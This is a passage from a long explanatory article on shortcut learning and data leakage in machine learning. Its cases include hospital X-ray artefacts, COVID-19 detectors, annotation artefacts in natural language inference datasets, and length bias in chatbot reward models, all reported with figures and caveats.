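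A model for predicting high blood pressure had a clearer fault. Its developers wanted to identify people who would develop the condition within a year, and the model scored very well on data from the following year. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, identified leakage as a major flaw. *REFORMS* explains that the features included drugs for high blood pressure, which are a sign that a doctor has already diagnosed it. Testing on a later year did not expose the leakage, because patients in that year's records were taking the same drugs. According to UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a university teaching page, the model went into use in Maine.

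Research published in 2025 and 2026 shows that the problem persists. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, from December 2025, examined models that predict what will happen during a hospital stay from the diagnosis codes for the same stay. Hospitals finalise those codes only after discharge, so a model making predictions during the stay would not have them. Some codes are nearly equivalent to the outcome, such as a code for brain death in a model that predicts death. The documentation for MIMIC, a widely used collection of hospital records, warns against using the codes this way.

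In other recent cases, the features include the data used to define the outcome. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review from October 2026, found that many models used the laboratory values that doctors use to define kidney disease. Such a model can automate the classification of patients who already have the disease, but a high score does not mean it can predict the disease early. *Label leakage unmasked*, a June 2026 audit of autism screening models, describes a more direct version. In two public datasets, the label comes from a questionnaire score, and existing studies generally used the questionnaire's answers or the score itself as features. Those models could perform well by learning the scoring rule.

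These studies cover published research, so they do not show how many models now used in hospitals have the same faults. The Epic and Maine examples are older, but they show that a model containing such a feature can be used in patient care.

Some developers now remove records from the period when doctors were probably already investigating the illness. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, a Brazilian study from May 2026, built a model from the records of 19,995 people, half of whom received a heart failure diagnosis in 2022. For those patients, the researchers discarded everything from the 12 months before the diagnosis, so that the model could not simply detect the tests and appointments that led up to it. This probably makes the model somewhat less accurate, since the discarded records may also contain real early symptoms.

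The cut-off also has to be the same for people without the disease. If patients' records stop a year before diagnosis while everyone else's continue, a model can learn to recognise the shorter records. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common version of this mistake in hospital data. Developers use the records of patients with sepsis only up to its onset, but the whole stay for everyone else. The model can then use events that normally happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, to identify patients who did not get sepsis.

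## Medical images: learning the hospital instead of the disease

Medical images contain traces of where and how staff made them. A chest X-ray usually shows a metal L or R that a technician placed beside the patient to mark the left or right side, and these markers differ between hospitals. Some machines add text. Scanners differ in contrast and noise, and hospitals differ in how they process and compress the files. The picture also shows the patient's position and any treatment devices, such as breathing tubes.

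These traces predict disease when sick and healthy patients have their X-rays in different places. A patient too ill to go to the radiology department, for example, is X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) notes that MIMIC-CXR, a widely used collection from a Boston hospital, contains unusually many intensive care patients, so tubes and drains in its images often indicate severe illness. In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, pacemakers can act as proxies for chronic heart disease.

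### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks trained at one hospital system work at another. They used chest X-rays from three American systems with very different rates of pneumonia:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
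| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's rate is high partly because most of its images came from portable machines. Its labels were also broader, counting pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. These are the AUCs:

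| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital system, the network trained on both did about as well as the network trained on that system alone, so its score of 0.931 on the combined test doesn't show a large gain from combining the data. The combined test is easier because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other images. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861.

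The networks could easily have used such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal letters were especially informative, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions could each identify the source on their own with at least 95% certainty.

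Training at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images had black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

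To check that the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two larger systems. Overall, 5% of each sample had pneumonia, but the split between the systems varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
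| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that this made them worse elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The lowest Indiana score, 0.641, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps the interval for the balanced sample. In the main experiment, the network trained on both systems had the highest Indiana score, so combining the data may have improved detection while inflating the internal score.

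### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a dataset in the same way. It had 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

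Networks trained on a second dataset, in which all the images came from one region of Spain, also did much worse on outside images. The researchers had expected fewer problems with this dataset. Its negative images came from a single hospital and its positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better, so the network's size probably didn't cause it. The outside images might have been harder to classify than the training images, since scientific papers tend to print clear cases. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

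They then used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the metal letters, the image corners and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained generative networks to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed letters and text.

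Such explanations can mislead, so DeGrave and colleagues also tested the model by editing images directly. When they swapped the metal letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These edits show that the letters and shoulders affected the predictions, although the published figures come from individual examples.

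The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of it disappeared on images from other hospitals, and they argued that shortcuts could also explain some of the rest. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex in those images too, which would help if more men than women in both datasets had the disease. The researchers did not measure how much such shortcuts contributed.

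Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, found that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled. It found no such shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, though these could still contain other shortcuts.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

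A network that relies on a shortcut can still do well on images from other hospitals if the shortcut reflects what doctors do everywhere. The usual example is the chest drain, a tube for treating a collapsed lung. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a drain, so a network can score well by detecting drains. It could then miss the condition in newly arrived emergency patients, who have no drain yet and most need the diagnosis.

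In an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and reports a much smaller gap for MedCLIP, a newer model trained on X-rays and medical text, which had AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

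This may be a sign of progress, but the drain labels were unreliable. Software produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected.

### Predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays

A knee X-ray should not show whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill of Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, and two colleagues trained networks to predict this from knee X-rays. The networks were surprisingly accurate, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*.

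*AI Shortcuts Create False Findings in Medical Imaging*, an article on the naturopathic news site NDNR, reports that a program using more than 25,000 X-rays predicted whether patients ate beans with 63% accuracy and whether they drank beer with 73% accuracy. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common each habit was. If 73% of the patients drank beer, a program that always predicted beer drinking would also be right 73% of the time.

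If the networks did beat that baseline, the images must contain something that correlates with diet. The researchers pointed to differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Suppose two clinics each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 70% of patients at one clinic drink beer, compared with 30% at the other. A network that recognises the clinic from its scanner can get 1,400 of the 2,000 patients right (70%) without any information about what an individual drinks.

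NDNR also mentions patient demographics. If men drink more beer and have larger knees, knee size would help predict beer drinking. This correlation would come from real differences between patients, not from an artefact of the equipment, but it would still not be an effect of beer on the knee.

Attempts to remove the shortcuts had little success. Hill said that a network prevented from learning one clue would learn another it had previously ignored. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. The beer result was so absurd that the researchers could tell something was wrong, but the same accuracy in predicting future knee pain could have been mistaken for a medical discovery.

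### Whether larger and more varied training data has helped

More data has helped somewhat, but not reliably. Much of the recent evidence comes from pathology, where hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Developers in pathology now use foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to many tasks.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the ten pathology foundation models it examined grouped images more strongly by hospital than by tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the hospital could be predicted with 93 to 99% accuracy from nine of the ten models. It also describes a later analysis of 20 models, where models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust.

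That correlation does not show that the extra data caused the improvement, because models trained on more data may also be newer and use better training methods. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) found that models trained on over 100 million image tiles performed about as well across different sources as models trained on far fewer.

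Model size has a similarly limited effect. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that foundation models were more robust than older convolutional networks, but that medium-sized ones matched or beat the largest. The training method may matter more. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training to counter differences in stain and scanner made every model tested more robust across hospitals.

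Adding data can make a model worse if the source of an image reveals its label. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with data from a Canadian breast screening programme, where only 149 of 5,997 examinations had suspicious findings. To improve detection, they added abnormal cases from two other collections, but the AUC on Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644.

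All the normal images still came from Canada, so any training image from elsewhere was abnormal, much as in the COVID-19 datasets. Although the researchers had processed all the images identically, a classifier could tell the three collections apart almost perfectly. They trained only the final layer of an existing model, so retraining the whole model might give different results.

Large chest X-ray collections have not solved the problem either. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of network on each of four collections, all with over 100,000 images, and found that the networks performed substantially worse on the other three. A network could also identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes this ability mainly to brightness and texture, not anatomy.

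*RoentMod* (2025) provides the best evidence for training on larger chest X-ray collections. Models trained on much larger collections did better on X-rays from Boston and Spain than a model trained on NIH images and artificially altered copies of them. This evidence would be weaker if the larger collections included images from the hospitals that supplied the test X-rays.

### Tests that remove or swap the image

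General multimodal models, which accept both text and images, can also use artefacts in the wording of a question. Leaving out the image is a simple way to check for this. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses, it often gave serious ones, including heart attacks and melanoma.

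Across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 kept about 57% of its accuracy above that level.

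In another experiment, whose result is harder to explain by luck, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could not have detected any disease, so the text must contain patterns that predict many of the answers. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

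Swapping images is a more direct test, because a model may behave unusually when an image is missing. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. If the new patient differed on the finding in question, a correct answer should change. If the new patient had the same status, it should stay the same. These are the results for six of the eight systems:

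| System | Accuracy on original questions | Correct answers that changed when they should | Correct answers that changed when they should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

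LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. The text-only model scored higher than two systems that received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on a group of questions whose correct answer was always yes, because it nearly always answered yes to such questions. The top three systems in the table did use the images, but kept about half of their correct answers when the right answer changed. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

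A model could pass the swap test by recognising the hospital, since a different patient's X-ray may also come from a different scanner or department. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore blacked out the region where radiologists had marked the finding. This changed 18 to 34% of the correct answers from the three systems that used the images, compared with 3 to 10% when they blacked out an equal area in a far corner. The marked region mattered, but most correct answers stayed the same without it. The systems may have relied on signs of disease elsewhere in the image, on artefacts or on the wording of the question.

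One result suggests that Gemma may have used the type of X-ray as a clue. Blacking out the marked region changed 72% of its correct answers on X-rays taken from back to front, the usual method for patients who can stand. It changed only 21% on those taken from front to back, which is common at the bedside. However, the two groups contained different mixes of diseases.

*JMed48k* (2026) tested 20 multimodal models on Japanese medical licensing questions with and without the images, and found large differences between them. Images helped the proprietary models far more often than they hurt them. One medical model, Hulu-Med 14B, did slightly worse with the images than without. When the answer options appeared only inside the image, the specialised medical models scored no better than chance.

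The newest general models can depend heavily on images when the questions require them. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a 522-task test of visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without. This suggests that the high image-free scores in *Mirage* are partly a fault of the benchmarks. But the tasks are not medical, and a model that needs an X-ray to answer may still be relying on signs of the scanner or a chest drain instead of signs of disease.

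## Text and language models: annotators' habits, sentence patterns and answer length

The text-only model beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark only because it could infer many of the answers from the wording. Language researchers had found the same weakness in their own datasets by 2018. People who write training examples develop habits, and a model can learn to predict the label from those habits.

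### Guessing the label from half of the example

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The second sentence is an entailment if it must be true given the first, a contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. To build SNLI, a widely used collection of such pairs, researchers gave crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked for one sentence of each kind. The instructions included an example based on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

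| Label | Second sentence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Use more general words |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Describe an incompatible activity |

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, so it had no way to check whether that sentence followed from the first. It still labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, and about 53% of those in MultiNLI, a later collection that covers more kinds of writing. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

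The model relied on clues left by the crowd workers' shortcuts. Negating a caption is an easy way to contradict it, so "nobody", "no" and "never" pointed to contradiction. So did "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any other activity in a photograph. "Animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Both words appear in an example in the instructions, which may have encouraged workers to use them. Sentence length was also a clue, since half of the neutral sentences had nine or more words, while 60% of the entailments had seven or fewer.

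These annotation artefacts do not make any label wrong. For example, "Nobody is outside" contradicts a caption about people in a park. The problem is that the workers used negation far more often for contradictions than for the other two labels.

Models given both sentences also seemed to use the clues. Gururangan and colleagues called the test pairs their classifier got right easy and the rest hard. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Easy pairs might be easier for other reasons, so *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced the first sentence with an uninformative one. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, still scored 23.3 percentage points higher on the easy pairs, and it scored below chance on the hard ones.

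### Pairs that share words but not meaning

Another clue requires both sentences. A worker can write an entailment quickly by deleting words from the caption, so a second sentence made entirely of words from the first is usually an entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training data that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it. They then built a test set called HANS, in which the rule gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. It covers three versions of the rule:

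| Where the second sentence's words come from | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the first sentence | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Consecutive words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best. The models nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped two people, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

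The questions were fairly hard for people too. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, so they were probably not using the word-overlap rule. The models' failure seems to have come largely from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to it, the same kinds of model generally did very well.

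Later models did better, though unevenly. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave HANS pairs to chatbots without any worked examples. The table gives accuracy on pairs where the second sentence does not follow, with a BERT model from *UNMASK* (2026) for comparison:

| Model | Words from anywhere | Consecutive words | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
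| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.2% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

Mistral's scores are less impressive than they look, because it seems to have leaned towards answering no. It got only about half of the pairs right when the second sentence followed from the first. GPT-4's improvement was real, since it got about 96% of those pairs right.

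### Whether current models still use the clues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the sentence pairs, which often leaves a human reader unable to choose a label. They then calculated how much of each model's performance survived:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy with all words − chance)

For example, the accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI fell from 87.8% to about 73%. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy. Seven large language models that answered directly kept 36 to 70% of theirs on MultiNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on MultiNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%).

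The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which has been online for years. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the second sentences, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the seven models tested did better on the pairs written to avoid the clues.

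This is good evidence that current models can use annotators' clues, but they do not depend on them, since the eight models got 93 to 98% of the clue-free pairs right when given complete sentences. A high score on MultiNLI does not show whether a model understands the sentences or uses the clues, and these models can apparently do both. The two sets of new pairs also differed in other ways, including sentence length, so the clues may not explain the whole gap between them.

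Replacing crowd workers with language models can make the artefacts stronger. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A classifier given only the second sentences scored 86 to 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. Swimming appears in about a third of the contradictions GPT-4 wrote. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem.

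Programs that generate questions leave artefacts too. In the logic test *JustLogic* (2025), true and false statements always appeared in the accompanying paragraph, in original or negated form, while uncertain ones did not. A rule using this difference and the wording of negations scored 79.6% when given the program's own symbols, higher than seven of ten language models. The artefact inflated weak models' scores much more than the strongest one's. On questions where the artefact could not help, GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B grew from 24 to 34 percentage points.

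Some newer datasets may have avoided the problem. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), which concerns Southeast Asian cultures, two models scored 21 to 29% when given only the second sentence, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. However, these are F1 scores, which can also be low when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. A classifier trained on the second sentences would be a stricter test.

### How selection linked dates to gender

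Much of the text that language models learn from was not written as training examples, so it does not contain crowd workers' habits. It can still contain selection artefacts, because some people are much more likely than others to be written about.

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by predicting hidden words. McMilin wrote simple sentences about someone being a child, a teenager or an adult in a particular year or country, and hid the pronoun. The years ran from 1801 to 2011. There were teenage boys and girls in every one of those years, so the year should not affect the choice between "he" and "she".

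The later the year, the more probability BERT and RoBERTa gave to female pronouns (correlations of 0.83 and 0.76). The probability of male pronouns fell only slightly (−0.12 and −0.29). Both models also gave female pronouns more probability in countries that the World Economic Forum ranks as more equal (0.48 and 0.72).

McMilin's explanation is that people usually need some access to resources to become well known enough for a Wikipedia article, and women used to have much less access than men. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 men and 1,000 women born in 1850, and the same numbers born in 1950. An encyclopaedia covers these people:

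| Birth year | Men with an article | Women with an article | Women's share of articles | Women's share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 20 | 2 | 9% | 50% |
| 1950 | 20 | 10 | 33% | 50% |

Birth year does not predict gender in the population, but it helps to predict gender among people with encyclopaedia articles, even if every article is accurate. Birth year and gender both influence whether a person gets an article, so looking only at people with articles creates an association between the two. Statisticians call this collider bias. In the loan file, by contrast, being short of money influenced both the use of the placeholder and default.

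The explanation is plausible, but McMilin assumed this selection process and did not measure it. The most direct check used the names of Reddit forums, ordered by the share of women among their commenters. RoBERTa's training data, unlike BERT's, included web pages shared on Reddit. The correlation between a forum's position in the list and female pronouns was 0.34 for RoBERTa and 0.05 for BERT. The difference fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in other ways, and some forum topics are not gender-neutral. McMilin also says that the result needs more robust testing.

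### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

A language model can use grammar as a proxy for subject matter. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) opens with a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" The model gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech: adverb, verb, name, verb.

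Shaib and colleagues call a frequent sequence of this kind a syntactic template. If many geography questions in the training data share a template, a model can learn to give geographical answers whenever it sees that template, whatever the words mean.

To test this, they built a training set in which each subject always appeared with the same template. They took facts from Wikipedia in 17 categories, such as the country a place is in or a person's occupation, and gave each category its own template that did not name the category. One sentence for countries was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which the model had to complete with "France". They trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an openly available language model, on 21,606 such examples.

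They then put each fact into its own category's template and into templates from other categories. They also varied the words. These are the accuracies for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters:

| Wording | Example | Own template | Another category's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 93% | 42% |
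| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 93% | 56% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | A fundamental association exists between Paris and | 84% | 50% |
| Random words | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 13% | 24% |

With the training wording, this model lost 54 percentage points when the link between template and category was broken. The smaller models lost 51 and 41 points, so greater size did not clearly reduce the loss. Versions of the models not previously trained to follow instructions lost between 45 and 57 points.

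The model did equally well with synonyms and antonyms, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that grammar can override meaning. Their example is not entirely convincing, because saying that Paris lacks a detachment from France presumably means that it is attached to France. Random words reduced accuracy to 13% even in the right template, so the nonsense question about Paris is striking but not typical, at least for these models.

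Another weakness of the design is that the wording never names the category, so the template is the model's only clue to which fact the researchers want. For example, one test sentence was "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", in a template from a category about what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province". The researchers wanted "Spain" and counted this as wrong, but "province" is a sensible way to finish the sentence. The experiment is strong evidence that models learn a link between grammar and subject when the training data contains one, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a clearly worded question.

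Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training instructions in which each task has a fixed set of templates. They counted a template as familiar for a given example if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it did not. Then they replaced words with synonyms and tested again:

| Model | Sentiment of short posts: familiar | Sentiment of short posts: unfamiliar | Inference: familiar | Inference: unfamiliar |
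|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

Three of the four models did much worse with unfamiliar templates. But some of this drop comes from sorting the templates by the model's own mistakes, since a model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close synonym. Many of the sentiment scores are also multiples of a sixth, an eighth or a ninth, so the samples may have been very small.

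Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because, of the models they tested, only OLMo is known to have trained on the data in question. They did not test reasoning models. They also report that relying on sentence patterns can make a model refuse harmful requests less consistently.

### Why reward models favour long answers

People who rate text can leave artefacts in training data, just as people who write it do. To improve a chatbot, developers often show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If raters tend to choose the longer answer, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. It could learn to reward bullet points or bold type in the same way.

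*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement that training on human ratings normally brings. The way improvement was measured may partly explain the result, since GPT-4, which researchers often use to judge answers, also rates longer ones higher.

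The effect on a chatbot can be large. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average answer length of the model Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words). *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between reward and answer length, and the correction it tested did not lower them.

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a correlation between length and reward does not prove that a reward model is biased. Naming the capital of France takes one word, while comparing two mortgages may take several paragraphs, and a good reward model would not score short and long answers equally on either question. Reward models can also favour shorter answers. In mathematics, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave markedly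 lower scores to longer solutions.

Researchers have tried several ways to separate length from quality. One, which *CoLD* (2025) describes, compares each answer with others of about the same length:

corrected reward = reward − average reward of answers of similar length

Suppose a reward model scores a short answer 5 and a long answer 7, when short answers average 4 and long ones average 7.5. Subtracting the average for each length gives +1 and −0.5, so the short answer now wins. Across 33 reward models, a correction for length raised the average score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, by 3.11 points. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that this type of correction assumes true quality does not depend on length. If long answers about mortgages really are better, the subtraction removes some of the credit for their quality along with the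 bias.

Another design gives the reward model two outputs and trains one to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it. Developers then use the second output to measure quality. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, this almost eliminates the correlation with length and largely preserves the model's ability to predict people's choices. But it has the same drawback of discarding any part of quality that correlates with length.

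*CoLD* describes a 2025 method that responds more directly to the objection. The method separates the reward into a length part and a quality part, then recombines them according to the question. In principle, length could count for a lot in the mortgage answer and very little in the answer about France, provided the method correctly estimates how much detail each question needs.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes a method that rescales the reward in chatbot training to discourage unnecessary length. The method raised Qwen3-8B's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average answer grew by only seven tokens. A preference for longer answers therefore cannot explain much of the gain, though a preference for some other feature, such as formatting, still could.

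## What the cases share: why a useful lead is not evidence of a cause

For most of these artefacts, changing the feature would not change the outcome. Answer length is an exception, because raters tend to choose the longer answer, so padding an answer can change its rating. The table compares ten features from the cases so far.

| Feature and the outcome it predicts | What produced the link | There when the model has to predict? | Will the link last? | What changing the feature would do |
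|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birth date; fraud | State staff changed the date after finding fraud | No | No, new claims have no altered dates | Nothing |
| 1 January birthday; unpaid loans (invented case) | Officials filled in unknown dates | Yes | Only while officials keep assigning that date | Nothing |
| Birth month; child's height score | Mothers and interviewers guessed the month | Yes | Until more families have birth certificates | Changes the calculated score but not the child |
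| Patient number; breast cancer | Contest organisers merged batches of records | Yes | Not for patients with numbers in a new range | Nothing |
| Hour of a blood test; survival | Doctors mostly see very sick patients at night | Yes | Until the hospital changes its routine | Probably nothing |
| Asthma; death from pneumonia | Doctors gave these patients intensive care | Yes | Not if the prediction leads doctors to withhold that care | Unclear, but withholding the care would cause deaths |
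| Metal letter on an X-ray; pneumonia | Hospitals use different letters and see different patients | Yes | Only at the same hospitals | Nothing |
| Chest drain; collapsed lung | Doctors had already treated the lung | Not for new patients | Only for patients already treated | Removing it too early could harm the patient |
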